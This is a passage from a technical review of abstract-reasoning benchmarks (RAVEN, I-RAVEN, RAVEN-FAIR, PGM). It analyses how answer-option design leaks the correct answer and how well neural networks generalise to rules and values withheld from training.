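All three networks that receive the options together lost accuracy, while none of the three that score each option separately did. This is consistent with the first group using the majority vote, which requires comparing the options.

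Networks that treat the options differently also differ in many other ways, so a better comparison changes only that treatment. Benny and colleagues made versions of LEN and CoPINet that score each option separately, and a version of their own MRNet that compares the options. They tested these on RAVEN and on RAVEN-FAIR, their rebalanced version of RAVEN.

| Network | RAVEN, one at a time | RAVEN, together | RAVEN-FAIR, one at a time | RAVEN-FAIR, together |
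|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEN | 29.9% | 72.9% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| CoPINet | 18.4% | 91.4% | 36.5% | 50.6% |
| MRNet | 84.0% | 96.6% | 86.8% | 88.4% |

Seeing the options together raised LEN's score by 43 points on RAVEN but by almost nothing on RAVEN-FAIR. For MRNet, the gain fell from 12.6 points to 1.6. CoPINet still gained 14 points on RAVEN-FAIR, which may mean that comparing options sometimes helps legitimately, or only that the network is weaker without one of its main parts. MRNet also shows that a network can score high on RAVEN without the shortcut, since it reached 84.0% while scoring options separately. The version that compared options presumably used both the matrix and the shortcut on many items.

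The original options may have lowered some networks' scores. On three of the two-figure layouts, WReN scored between 6% and 9%, clearly worse than guessing. A network that has learned very little may still rate, say, larger or darker figures slightly higher, and so tend to pick an extreme option. In RAVEN the correct panel shares each of its values with most of the other options, so it is rarely the extreme one. If this is right, a low score on RAVEN understates what such a network has learned.

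### What SCL does instead

SCL, which works quite differently from CoPINet, lost no accuracy when the options changed. One part of the network picks out objects in each panel, another extracts features of those objects, and a third compares a single feature across all nine panels of a completed grid to detect a relation. The same small relation network processes every feature, so it can learn different versions of progression for size and colour only by treating the incoming numbers differently. When Wu and colleagues gave each feature its own relation network, accuracy on the rebalanced items fell from 95.0% to 12.3%.

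With RAVEN's grid blanked out, SCL scored 12.2%, in line with guessing. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey lists 94.2% for this test, which appears to be a mistake, since Hu and colleagues reported that figure for CoPINet. SCL's low score is unsurprising because it scores each option separately, and without the grid, a single panel contains little information about whether it is correct. The test confirms that SCL's 91.6% on whole items depended on the grid, but a network could still use the grid in some way other than the intended one.

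Wu and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could recover the generator's attribute values from SCL's internal features. They recovered 99.4% of the values for single central figures and 79.8% for figures in three-by-three grids. One unit closely followed size, with an output of roughly 5 minus 2.5 times the size value. In the side-by-side layout, the relation network's outputs also formed separate clusters for the different rules. SCL therefore represents the properties that the rules are about, but this does not by itself show that it uses them to choose an answer. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) compares the behaviour of four networks with that of people and concludes that SCL comes closest to human relational reasoning.

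### The comparison with people

RAVEN's makers had also tested people, who averaged 84.4%, with a high of 95.5% on single central figures and a low of 79.6% on three-by-three grids. Zhang and colleagues wrote that CoPINet "surpasses human performance", but they called the comparison unfair because the people had no similar training. The shortcut is a more serious objection, because even if the people had practiced more, CoPINet's score would have been little evidence that it could find rules. CoPINet scored 46.1% on the rebalanced options, far below the human average. Małkiński and Mańdziuk now consider results on the original dataset inconclusive and advise researchers to use the rebalanced one.

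SCL's 95.0% is again above the human average, and SCL also scores higher than people on every layout. This comparison does not depend on the majority vote, but it has another weakness, because the people answered items with the original options. They could see all eight at once, so some may have noticed which features were common and scored higher. Or the close distractors may have led them to more mistakes than the rebalanced ones would have. The human sample also seems to have been small, since all seven layout averages are whole multiples of 1/44, which would fit about 44 answers per layout.

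## I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR: two repairs of the answer options

The two groups that found the flaw in RAVEN each published a repaired version in 2020. Hu and colleagues released Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN), and Benny and colleagues released RAVEN-FAIR. Both keep RAVEN's context panels and correct answers but replace the distractors, so that a majority vote among the options no longer reliably gives the answer. I-RAVEN uses a fixed, symmetrical arrangement of options, while RAVEN-FAIR uses a random arrangement that still leaves a clue to the answer.

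### I-RAVEN's eight combinations

Hu and colleagues' program picks three attributes of the correct panel and one alternative value for each. It then builds the answer options in three rounds. In the first round, it copies the correct panel and changes the first attribute in the copy, which makes two options. In the second, it copies both and changes the second attribute in the copies, which makes four. The third round does the same with the third attribute, which makes eight options, one for each combination of correct and alternative values.

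*I-RAVEN-X* is a later benchmark that makes its answer options the same way I-RAVEN does. In their paper on it, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) show an I-RAVEN item with each panel's three attributes written as numbers.

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 5, 5 | 6, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Middle | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 6, 1, 7 | 4, 1, 7 | ? |

The first attribute takes the values 3, 4 and 6 once in each row, and the other two are constant along a row, so the missing panel is (3, 1, 7). The alternative values are 7, 2 and 5, so the other seven options are (7, 1, 7), (3, 2, 7), (3, 1, 5), (7, 2, 7), (7, 1, 5), (3, 2, 5) and (7, 2, 5).

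Each value appears in four of the eight options, so a majority vote ties on every attribute. Counting each option's differences from the other seven does not identify the answer either, because every option has the same total. An option differs from four others on each of the three attributes, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 differences. In RAVEN, the correct panel's total was always 7, and the distractors' totals were almost always higher.

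The options can be pictured as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single attribute. Every corner has three neighbours, and the cube's shape doesn't distinguish one corner from another. Uniformity is an attribute that follows no rule in RAVEN and serves only to distract. Hu and colleagues also kept it the same in every option, so a solver cannot use it to reject a distractor as out of place.

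Tests for people already used a similar design. According to Yang and Kunda, IMak, an item generator that Blum and Holling released in 2018, makes the options for its three-rule items from two values of each of three attributes.

### RAVEN-FAIR's chains of changes

Benny and colleagues' program starts with the correct panel as the only option. It picks one of the existing options at random, copies it and changes one attribute. If the new panel breaks the item's rules, the program adds it to the options. If the panel follows the rules, the item would have two right answers, so the program discards it and tries again. It repeats these steps until there are eight options. Some distractors are therefore altered copies of other distractors and differ from the correct panel in several attributes.

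The next table shows a set that this procedure could produce from a pentagon of size 3 and colour 5.

| Option | Copied from | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | Pentagon | 3 | 5 |
| Distractor 1 | Correct | Triangle | 3 | 5 |
| Distractor 2 | Distractor 1 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| Distractor 3 | Distractor 1 | Triangle | 1 | 5 |
| Distractor 4 | Correct | Pentagon | 3 | 7 |
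| Distractor 5 | Distractor 2 | Circle | 3 | 2 |
| Distractor 6 | Distractor 1 | Triangle | 3 | 9 |
| Distractor 7 | Distractor 3 | Triangle | 1 | 4 |

The most common values are triangle, size 3 and colour 5, so a majority vote would pick distractor 1. In other sets, the vote would pick the correct answer. The program could also base all seven distractors directly on the correct panel, which would recreate RAVEN's pattern. If it chooses among the existing options with equal probability, this happens once in 5,040 items on average.

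### How large a leak the answer-only test can detect

A network that guesses on all 14,000 test items will rarely score exactly 12.5%. The standard error of its score is

√(0.125 × 0.875 / 14,000) = 0.0028,

or 0.28 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of chance, between roughly 11.9% and 13.1%. A score above that range is evidence that the options give something away.

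Hu and colleagues' answer-only ResNet scored 12.2% on I-RAVEN, about one standard error below chance. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give this score as 12.5% in their text and 12.2% in their results table, a negligible difference. Benny and colleagues' answer-only ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR, about 17 standard errors above chance. Using the correction for lucky guesses applied earlier to PGM, this is equivalent to reliably picking the right answer on 5.4% of the items and guessing on the rest.

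Małkiński and Mańdziuk conclude that RAVEN-FAIR keeps some of the bias, and they recommend I-RAVEN. They write as if one model had produced both scores, but Hu and colleagues tested I-RAVEN with a different ResNet from the one Benny and colleagues used on RAVEN-FAIR. On RAVEN's original options, Hu and colleagues' ResNet scored about 8 points lower, so it made less use of an obvious clue. Part of the gap between 12.2% on I-RAVEN and 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR may therefore come from the networks.

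CoPINet, the network built to compare options, scored 14.2% on I-RAVEN when given only the answer options, which is six standard errors above chance. Hu and colleagues describe their answer-only scores as almost at the level of random guessing. That is a fair description of the size of the effect, since 14.2% is equivalent to knowing about 2% of the answers and guessing the rest, but the leak still seems to be real. It can't come from the arrangement of the options, because all eight positions are equivalent, so it probably comes from the values themselves. The rules may produce some values more often than the program draws them as alternatives, which would make correct panels look slightly different from distractors on average.

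A result from Benny and colleagues fits this explanation. They replaced RAVEN's distractors with random panels unrelated to the correct answer, and a ResNet given only the answer options scored 13.5%, between three and four standard errors above chance.

An overall score can also hide a leak that affects only one layout. Each of the seven layouts has 2,000 test items. If a leak let a network score 15% on one layout and it scored 12.5% on the rest, its overall score would be 12.9%, which is within the range of luck. Its score on the leaking layout alone would be more than three standard errors above chance, even though the standard error for 2,000 items is larger, at 0.74 points. These standard errors cover only luck in answering the test items. A network trained again from a different starting point may score differently, so a researcher looking for a small leak would need several training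 runs.

### Guessing the centre of the tree

Yang and Kunda point out that the options in RAVEN-FAIR still contain a clue to the answer. If each option is drawn as a dot, with a line joining it to the option it was copied from, the options form a tree that grows outward from the correct panel. Someone who worked this out could pick the option nearest the centre and beat chance over many items. They therefore call RAVEN-FAIR valid for a single item but not for the whole dataset. A network trains on thousands of items, so it could learn to use the clue.

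An idealised calculation, not taken from any of the RAVEN papers, suggests how much the centre could help. Suppose a guesser could see which pairs of options the program had linked by copying, but not which came first, and that each new option was equally likely to be a copy of any existing one. Mathematicians call the result a random recursive tree and have studied how to find its starting point, or root. Coll Josifov, Devroye and Lugosi (2026), in *A study of centrality measures in random recursive trees*, credit John Haigh with showing that the best single guess is the centroid, the point whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the original points (four when there are eight options).

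The centroid is the best guess because the tree could have grown from it in the most orders. When the options can be told apart, a formula in *Finding Adam in random growing trees* (2014) gives the number of orders as 8! divided by the product of the branch sizes. An option's branch is the option itself plus everything copied from it, directly or indirectly. In the table above, the correct panel has a branch of eight, distractor 1 has six, distractors 2 and 3 have two each, and the rest have one. The tree could therefore have grown from the correct panel in 40,320 / (8 × 6 × 2 × 2) = 210 orders. The same calculation starting from distractor 1 gives 630. All orders are equally likely, so a guesser should favor distractor 1 over the correct panel by three to one, even though that guess is wrong in this case.

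How often the guess succeeds over all possible trees depends on how the seven distractors are divided among the branches that hang from the correct panel. If one branch contains five or more, the correct panel is off-centre. If one contains exactly four, the correct panel ties with the first option on that branch, because the link between them splits the eight options into two groups of four. If no branch contains more than three, the correct panel is alone at the centre.

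In this kind of growth, any given distractor is equally likely to end up in a branch of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7. An average of 7 × 1/7 = 1 distractor per tree is therefore in a branch of size *k*. Each such branch contains *k* distractors, so the average number of branches of size *k* is 1/*k*. Seven distractors leave room for only one branch of four or more, so for those sizes 1/*k* is also the probability that the branch exists:

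- off-centre: 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.510
- tied: 1/4 = 0.250
- alone at the centre: 1 − 0.510 − 0.250 = 0.240

A guesser who picks the centre and breaks ties with a coin toss succeeds with probability 0.240 + 0.250/2 = 0.365, almost three times chance and more than twice the ResNet's 17.2%.

Adding options would not remove the clue. As the tree grows, the success rate of picking its centre falls only towards 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, while that of random guessing falls towards zero. The 31% limit depends on how the centre is defined. Picking the option with the most direct neighbours is enough on RAVEN, but Coll Josifov and colleagues report that this method almost never finds the root in large random trees.

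A real guesser has to infer the links from the panels, so the 36.5% does not estimate RAVEN-FAIR's actual leak. For example, distractors 2 and 6 in the table differ only in colour, although the program did not copy either from the other. The values in the panels might, however, contain clues that the shape of the tree does not. The calculation shows that the ResNet may have missed much of the available information, so its 17.2% is only a lower bound on the leak.

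### Plausible distractors and uninformative ones

Random distractors would remove most of the clues in the options, but they would also make the items much easier for a solver who sees the grid. Benny and colleagues' ResNet scores show both effects.

| Distractors | Answer-only | Grid and one option at a time |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN: one change to the correct panel | 80.2% | 40.4% |
| RAVEN-FAIR: one change to any existing option | 17.2% | 58.4% |
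| Random panels of the same kind | 13.1% | 82.9% |
| Random panels of any kind | 13.5% | 94.4% |

RAVEN-FAIR is somewhat easier than RAVEN, but it removes most of the clues to the correct answer from the answer options. Yang and Kunda agree with Benny and colleagues that plausible distractors inevitably reveal a little about the correct answer.

I-RAVEN weakens that argument. Its distractors differ from the correct panel in an average of 12/7, or about 1.7, attributes. In the idealised version of RAVEN-FAIR, the average distractor is just under two copying steps from the correct panel, so the two datasets' distractors should be about equally close to the answer. Distractors can be this close without giving the answer away if all the options resemble one another to the same degree.

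I-RAVEN does not seem to be easier as a result. WReN, LEN and CoPINet each scored 4 to 10 points lower on it than on RAVEN-FAIR, although the comparison is rough because the two groups trained the networks separately.

I-RAVEN's symmetric options reward partial solutions more than RAVEN's do. Each attribute that a solver works out halves the number of remaining options, so one correct value raises the success rate to 25% and two raise it to 50%. In a RAVEN item where two distractors change the type, two the size and three the colour, one correct value leaves five or six options and two leave three or four, so the success rate is at most 20% with one value and 33% with two. CoPINet's 46.1% on I-RAVEN is therefore below the 50% that a network would score if it always found two of the three values and never the third. In layouts with eight rules, a solver can also ignore five of them, because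 the options differ in only three attributes.

In return, a wrong answer is more informative. A solver who chooses (3, 1, 5) in the item above has the first two attributes right and the third wrong. Pallentin and colleagues built the HeiQ, their matrix test for people, partly to make errors informative. Its distractors cover the possible combinations of correctly and incorrectly applied rules, so an examiner can infer which rules a person missed. Researchers could analyse a network's errors on I-RAVEN in the same way.

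Pallentin and colleagues report that counting recurring features is enough to identify the answer to about half the items in Raven's Advanced test, and to between 35% and 75% of the items in four other matrix tests. The HeiQ's balanced options block this strategy, but its scores still correlate at 0.81 with scores on Raven's test. A test with balanced options therefore seems to measure much the same ability, at least in people.

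### Clues that remain in the grid

As with PGM, an answer-only test can't detect shortcuts in the grid, and the I-RAVEN item above has two possible ones. One is to reject any option in which an attribute has a value it never takes in the grid. The first attribute is never 7 and the second is never 2, so this leaves (3, 1, 7) and (3, 1, 5), and a 50% chance of choosing correctly. The other is to pick the option most similar to (4, 1, 7), the panel beside the gap. This gives the right answer. Neither shortcut requires the solver to find out how the first attribute varies or to look for a rule that the rows share.

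Arithmetic suggests such methods could work on many items. Suppose an attribute has ten possible values, as colour does in RAVEN, and the program draws the alternative value evenly from the nine wrong ones. If the attribute follows a distribution of three values, only two of those nine appear in the grid, so a solver could reject the alternative 78% of the time because it is absent from the grid. If the attribute is constant along the row, only the correct value matches the neighbouring panel. If it rises or falls by one or two steps, choosing the value closer to the neighbour's succeeds about 72% of the time. These figures show what a network could gain from the grid without using the rules, but they are not evidence that any network does this.

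Generators for human tests often include distractors that would defeat such methods. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* describes a program that offers ten distractors for each item. Three copy the panels to the left of, above and diagonally across from the gap. A person who picks the option most like a neighbouring panel would choose one of these copies and be wrong. I-RAVEN's options include a neighbour's values only when the rule or the random draw happens to produce them.

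Researchers could extend the answer-only test to look for shortcuts in the grid by training a network on the options and the two panels of the bottom row, without the complete rows that a solver needs to confirm a rule. A high score would show that a network can answer many items without comparing rows. Even if the score were low, a network trained on whole items might have learned a separate detector for each familiar combination of rule and attribute rather than general relations. Researchers can investigate that possibility only by leaving some combinations out of training.

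## Tests on rules and values left out of training

Barrett and colleagues built such tests into PGM. The neutral split is one of eight divisions of the dataset, which they call regimes. In the other seven, every test item requires something that the training items lack. The validation items, which researchers use during development, resemble the training items in all eight regimes. The drop from a network's validation score to its test score therefore measures how much worse it performs on unfamiliar material.

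### What each regime withholds

| Regime | Missing from training | Example of a test item |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Every second shade and size | A progression through shades 1, 3 and 7, after training on shades 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the shades and sizes | A progression through sizes 5, 7 and 8, after training on sizes 0 to 4 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples | XOR in line type alongside progression in shape size, after training on each with other partners |
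| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes | Any rule on line colour alongside any rule on shape size |
| Held-out triples | 7 of 29 triples | Progression in shape size, after training on progression in other attributes and other relations in shape size |
| Held-out line type | All rules about line type | OR in line type |
| Held-out shape colour | All rules about shape colour | Progression in shape colour |

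The pairs and triples in the table are only illustrations, since Barrett and colleagues drew the actual ones at random. The seven held-out triples include one for each attribute, if shape colour and line colour count separately. In the interpolation regime, ten ordered values alternate between training and test, so one test value lies just beyond the end of the training range and requires a little extrapolation.

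No regime removes a whole relation. A network that meets an unfamiliar progression at test time has always trained on progressions in something else.

### How much WReN carried over

The next table gives WReN's scores in each regime and those of the answer-only ResNet-50. The fourth column, which is not in the original paper, is the share of WReN's above-chance validation accuracy that remained on the test items, calculated as (test − 12.5) / (validation − 12.5).

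| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Share kept | Answer-only, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 99% | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 78% | 18.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 57% | 15.0% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 43% | 12.7% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 13% | 11.6% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 8% | 14.1% |
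| Held-out line type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 4% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing raw test scores between regimes, because some test sets may be harder than others. For example, every item in the two pair regimes has at least two rules, and WReN did poorly on such items even when nothing about them was new. In interpolation, by contrast, training with half as many shades and sizes made the items easier, which is why the validation score is so high. The share of above-chance accuracy kept roughly adjusts for these differences. WReN lost about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy on unfamiliar values between familiar ones, about half on familiar rules in new combinations, and nearly all of it in the other regimes.

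Clues in the answer options do not explain WReN's better results. It leads the answer-only network by 46 points on interpolation, 27 on triple pairs and 14.5 on attribute pairs. The two networks' scores are identical to the decimal place on line type and shape colour, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

A low answer-only score in these regimes means that a clue learned in training did not transfer, but the test options may still contain clues of their own. The 11.6% score on held-out triples is reliably worse than guessing, because with 200,000 test items the standard error of the score from random guessing is 0.07 percentage points. The network must have learned a preference from the familiar triples that lowered its score on the new ones.

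WReN's 19.0% on held-out triples may also overstate its success. A test item needs only one held-out triple, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* points out that the item's other rules can be familiar. A network could use those rules to reject some of the options and then guess among the rest.

### Better networks, uneven gains

In *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) extended WReN's single round of pairwise comparisons to several. Their network, MLRN, reached 98.0% on the familiar items of the neutral regime, 35 points above WReN. According to the comparison in *Slot Abstractors*, MLRN scored 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation. Both scores are lower than WReN's.

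Many researchers did not run the harder tests. *Slot Abstractors* compares its network with ten earlier ones and leaves out any that had only a score for the neutral regime. Even among these ten, only five had results for every regime, and four, including MLRN, had none for any regime with held-out rules.

The Slot Abstractor (2024) was designed to transfer better. It first divides each panel into "slots", vectors that each describe one object. It learns to do this without labels, by reconstructing the panel from its slots. The next part of the network computes how similar the objects are and passes on only the pattern of similarities. If *z*ᵢ is the description of object *i*, and *s*ᵢ is a vector that at first contains only the object's position, one step replaces *s*ᵢ with

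Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*(*s*ⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( *q*(*z*ᵢ) · *k*(*z*ⱼ) / √*D* ).

The functions *q*, *k* and *v* are learned, and *D* is the length of the vectors. The descriptions *z* affect only the weights, so later layers receive information about how alike two objects are but not about what either looks like. A rule learned from these similarities is more likely to apply to shades the network has never reasoned about.

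The design seems to have helped with unfamiliar values. The Slot Abstractor scored 91.6% on interpolation, the same as on familiar items, and 39.3% on extrapolation, more than twice WReN's score. But the researchers trained its slot-finding part on panels from the neutral regime, which include every shade and size, so that part had already been exposed to the values that the interpolation and extrapolation regimes are supposed to withhold. WReN did not have this advantage. The researchers defend this kind of training by arguing that people do not relearn how to see for each task.

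Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, report results for their own network, PoNG, and for DRNet, a 2024 network that merges the output of two image encoders.

| Regime | WReN (2018) | Slot Abstractor (2024) | DRNet (2024) | PoNG (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 91.6% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
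| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 97.7% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 63.3% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 20.4% | 48.8% | 46.1% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| Held-out line type | 14.4% | 16.7% | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 12.6% |

Scores on the different regimes no longer rise and fall together. Some networks now do nearly as well on new combinations of familiar rules as on familiar items, and the best score on held-out triples has reached almost 50%. Scores on held-out shape colour have hardly changed. The highest in either comparison is 16.9%, from Benny and colleagues' MRNet, which also has the highest score on held-out line type, at 30.1%.

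Small differences between these scores mean little, because *Slot Abstractors* reports a single trained network for each regime. The published tables may also contain copying errors. ARII, a 2022 network, has an interpolation score of 72.0% in *Slot Abstractors* but 57.8% in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's table, the same score that MLRN has in the earlier comparison.

### Training networks to name the rules

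PoNG was also trained with labels that identify the rules in each item, a method Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2018. Their label for each item is a string of twelve binary digits, one for each kind of object, attribute and relation. An item with progressions in the colour and number of shapes has ones for shape, colour, number and progression, and zeros for the rest. WReN was trained to predict this string as well as choose an answer. When an item has several rules, the string does not record which relation belongs to which attribute.

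Training WReN to name the rules helped most when test items combined familiar rules in new ways. Its score rose from 41.9% to 56.3% on triple pairs and from 27.2% to 51.7% on attribute pairs. On extrapolation to larger values, its validation score rose from 69.3% to 93.6% but its test score fell slightly, so it became much better at familiar values without improving on larger ones.

Song and Yuan (2025) found the same pattern in Johnny, a much stronger network. Johnny cuts each panel into patches, judges each patch separately and averages the results. In the labelled version, the network also learns one vector for each possible rule label, and training pushes its summary of an item's context panels towards the vectors for that item's rules.

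| Regime | WReN | WReN with naming | Johnny, basic version | Johnny with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 67.4% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 56.3% | 45.1% | 98.0% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% | 29.3% | 98.0% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 20.1% | 23.1% | 28.5% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 15.5% | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| Held-out line type | 14.4% | 16.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
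| Held-out shape colour | 12.5% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

Without labels, Johnny also scores high on familiar items (97.9%) but poorly when their rules are recombined. Adding labels almost eliminated this weakness, probably because they show which parts of an item belong to separate rules. Once the network treats two rules separately, a new pair of them contains nothing it hasn't been trained on. The labels cannot do the same for a triple that never occurs in training, and scores on held-out triples barely improved.

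WReN chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when it also predicted the rules correctly, and 34.8% of the time when it did not. The relation mattered most, with accuracy of 86.8% when WReN predicted it correctly and 32.1% when it did not. For the attribute, the figures were 79.5% and 49.0%. If these figures come from the same items as WReN's overall accuracy of 76.9%, it predicted the rules correctly on about (76.9 − 34.8) / (87.4 − 34.8) = 80% of items.

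Barrett and colleagues take these results to mean that predicting the relation is critical to solving the item. But item difficulty may explain part of the link, because faint differences in size, for instance, make the relation harder to predict and the right panel harder to choose. The 34.8% accuracy is also far above chance, so the network often chose the right panel even when it predicted the rules incorrectly. In those cases, it may have used a shortcut or got only one digit of the string wrong.

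Researchers have since applied the idea to models that combine text and images. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) bases its text descriptions of PGM items on the binary strings. It also introduces its own version of PGM, with attribute values that people can easily tell apart.

### How distractors affect what a network learns

A network could also fail on new rules because its training items never required it to compare rows. Hill, Santoro and colleagues, who also made PGM, tested this in a follow-up, *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (2019). Its items are smaller, with two rows and four options. The top row has three panels that follow a relation in one attribute, such as a progression in the number of shapes. The bottom row has two panels, and the correct option completes the same relation, usually in a different attribute,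 such as line colour.

In ordinary training, the distractors had random values of the bottom row's attribute. A random value rarely completes any relation with the two panels before it. A network can therefore pick the one option that completes a relation without checking whether the top row has the same relation. To test this, Hill and colleagues trained a network without the top row. It reached 97% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

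They then chose distractors that each complete the bottom row by a different relation. One option might use OR, another AND and another XOR, and only the top row determines which is right. Without the top row, a network trained on these contrasting distractors scored 32%.

The next table shows how networks scored on material left out of training. In each pair of scores, the first is after contrasting training and the second is after ordinary training.

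| Left out of training | Tested with contrasting distractors | Tested with random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairings of top-row and bottom-row attributes | 87%, 48% | 70%, 82% |
| Shape colour | 78%, 50% | 51%, 61% |
| Line type | 76%, 45% | 50%, 57% |
| Every second value | 93%, 45% | 65%, 89% |
| The upper half of the values | 62%, 43% | 45%, 44% |

These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives 83% and 58% for the pairings, instead of 87% and 48%.

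Networks trained with contrasting distractors did much better when the test also had them, and mostly worse when it did not. Part of their advantage therefore comes from familiarity with the kind of distractor in the test. But networks trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 88% and 79% on unfamiliar pairings, close to the better score in each column, so learning to compare rows lowered their scores on the other items only slightly.

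WReN gained the most from contrasting training. On a test with both kinds of distractor, ten WReNs averaged 95% after contrasting training and 72% after ordinary training. The standard deviation was under 2 points with contrasting training and 21 points without it, even though the networks within each group differed only in their random starting values. Hill and colleagues conclude that several different solutions fit ordinary training data well and only some transfer. This is a reason to distrust any PGM result from a single trained network.

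Song and Yuan also argue that networks learn the boundary between correct and wrong answers from whichever wrong options they are given. They gave Johnny many more wrong answers, as 256 learned vectors that represent pieces of panels. This raised its interpolation score from 82.5% to 87.3% but changed its scores in the other six regimes by at most 1.4 points. The number of wrong options may matter less than whether they follow a wrong relation.

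### Leaving out an entire relation

In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) withheld more than PGM's regimes do. One version of the I-RAVEN training set had no progressions in any attribute, and another had no progressions or arithmetic. Li trained three networks on each version. One was a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which was trained from scratch and received each panel as a list of attribute values. The other two, CoPINet and DCNet (the Dual-Contrast Network), received images.

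| Network | One rule left out: tested on that rule | Tested on familiar rules | Two rules left out: tested on those rules | Tested on familiar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.0% | 92.6% | 31.5% | 93.4% |
| CoPINet | 30.3% | 58.5% | 16.1% | 72.8% |
| DCNet | 36.4% | 56.9% | 23.9% | 77.4% |

The transformer's 47.0% is well above chance, but it may have reached that score without working out any progressions. On I-RAVEN, correctly predicting two of the three attributes that differ between the options is enough for 50%. Li does not specify whether some attributes in the test items followed familiar rules, but if they did, the transformer could have reached its score this way.

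Its detailed results fit this explanation. For single central figures, it produced 96.9% of the answer's tokens (the units of text it writes) correctly but chose the right option only 45.3% of the time. If each number, comma and bracket in Li's format is a token, a panel's description has 17 tokens. If each wrong answer had one wrong token, token accuracy would be 1 − 0.547/17, or 96.8%.

Li concludes that such networks often depend on memorisation and local pattern matching. The experiment does not quite establish this, because Li did not test a network trained on all the rules on the same progression items. Progressions may be harder than the familiar rules even for a network that has trained on them. Li gives neither the size of the reduced training sets nor results from repeated runs. Removing every item with a progression anywhere would discard a large part of I-RAVEN, since each item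 has several rules. The two image networks also scored higher on the familiar items when Li left out a second rule, so those scores are not a fixed baseline. The transformer may have outperformed CoPINet and DCNet mainly because its input meant it did not have to recognise shapes and shades.

### What the failures mean

WReN coped with new combinations of rules, so Barrett and colleagues reject the harshest of several explanations for its poor scores on held-out material, that it learned no relations and only the particular patterns in its training items. The interpolation results are also evidence against that explanation. A network that had memorised particular triples of shades would fail on shades it had never seen, but WReN kept more than three quarters of its above-chance accuracy.

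A more plausible explanation is that networks learn a relation separately for each attribute. They would then handle new values and new combinations of rules, but not a familiar relation in an unfamiliar attribute, which is roughly how WReN performed. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* tested this more strictly than PGM does. It trained networks to recognise 35 of 40 rules, each a relation in one attribute. It then presented a row that followed one of the other five rules and measured whether the network represented that row more similarly to another row that followed the same rule or to one that followed a different unfamiliar rule.

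All four networks did better than chance, so some of what they learned about the relations transferred between attributes. They learned to recognise the trained arithmetic rules more accurately than the logical ones, but three of them made more errors on unfamiliar arithmetic rules than on any other kind. Those three had apparently learned arithmetic in a form tied to the attributes they trained on. The task is also easier than a matrix, because it has only two options and requires only a judgement of similarity.

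Barrett and colleagues offer a third explanation for WReN's low extrapolation score. The extrapolation regime uses the same rules as the interpolation regime, so WReN may have failed because it could not properly perceive shades and sizes outside its training range. In that case the score would be weak evidence about its reasoning. The Slot Abstractor's result makes this explanation less convincing, at least as a complete one. Its image-processing component had been exposed to the full range of values, yet the model scored only 39.3%. Hill and colleagues' results also weaken the explanation, because changing the distractors raised accuracy on unfamiliar large values from 43% to 62% without adding any large values to the training set.

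Perception cannot easily explain the failure on shape colour either. PGM varies attributes at random when they are not part of a rule, so the training items in that regime probably contain shapes in every shade. If so, the regime trains the network to ignore shape colour, because it never affects the answer, and then tests the network on rules that depend on it.

A newer dataset, A-I-RAVEN, avoids this problem. The withheld attribute stays constant along each row in training, so a network has to use it to find the answer, and follows a different rule in testing. On the version that withholds colour, Małkiński and Mańdziuk's PoNG scored 80.3%, compared with 12.6% on shape colour in PGM. This comparison makes PoNG look better than it is, because in an item with one set of rules, a solver that handles every attribute except colour and guesses among the remaining answers is right at least half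 the time. When two attributes changed their rules at once, PoNG scored between 32.1% and 44.7%, while the same kind of guessing would be right at least a quarter of the time.

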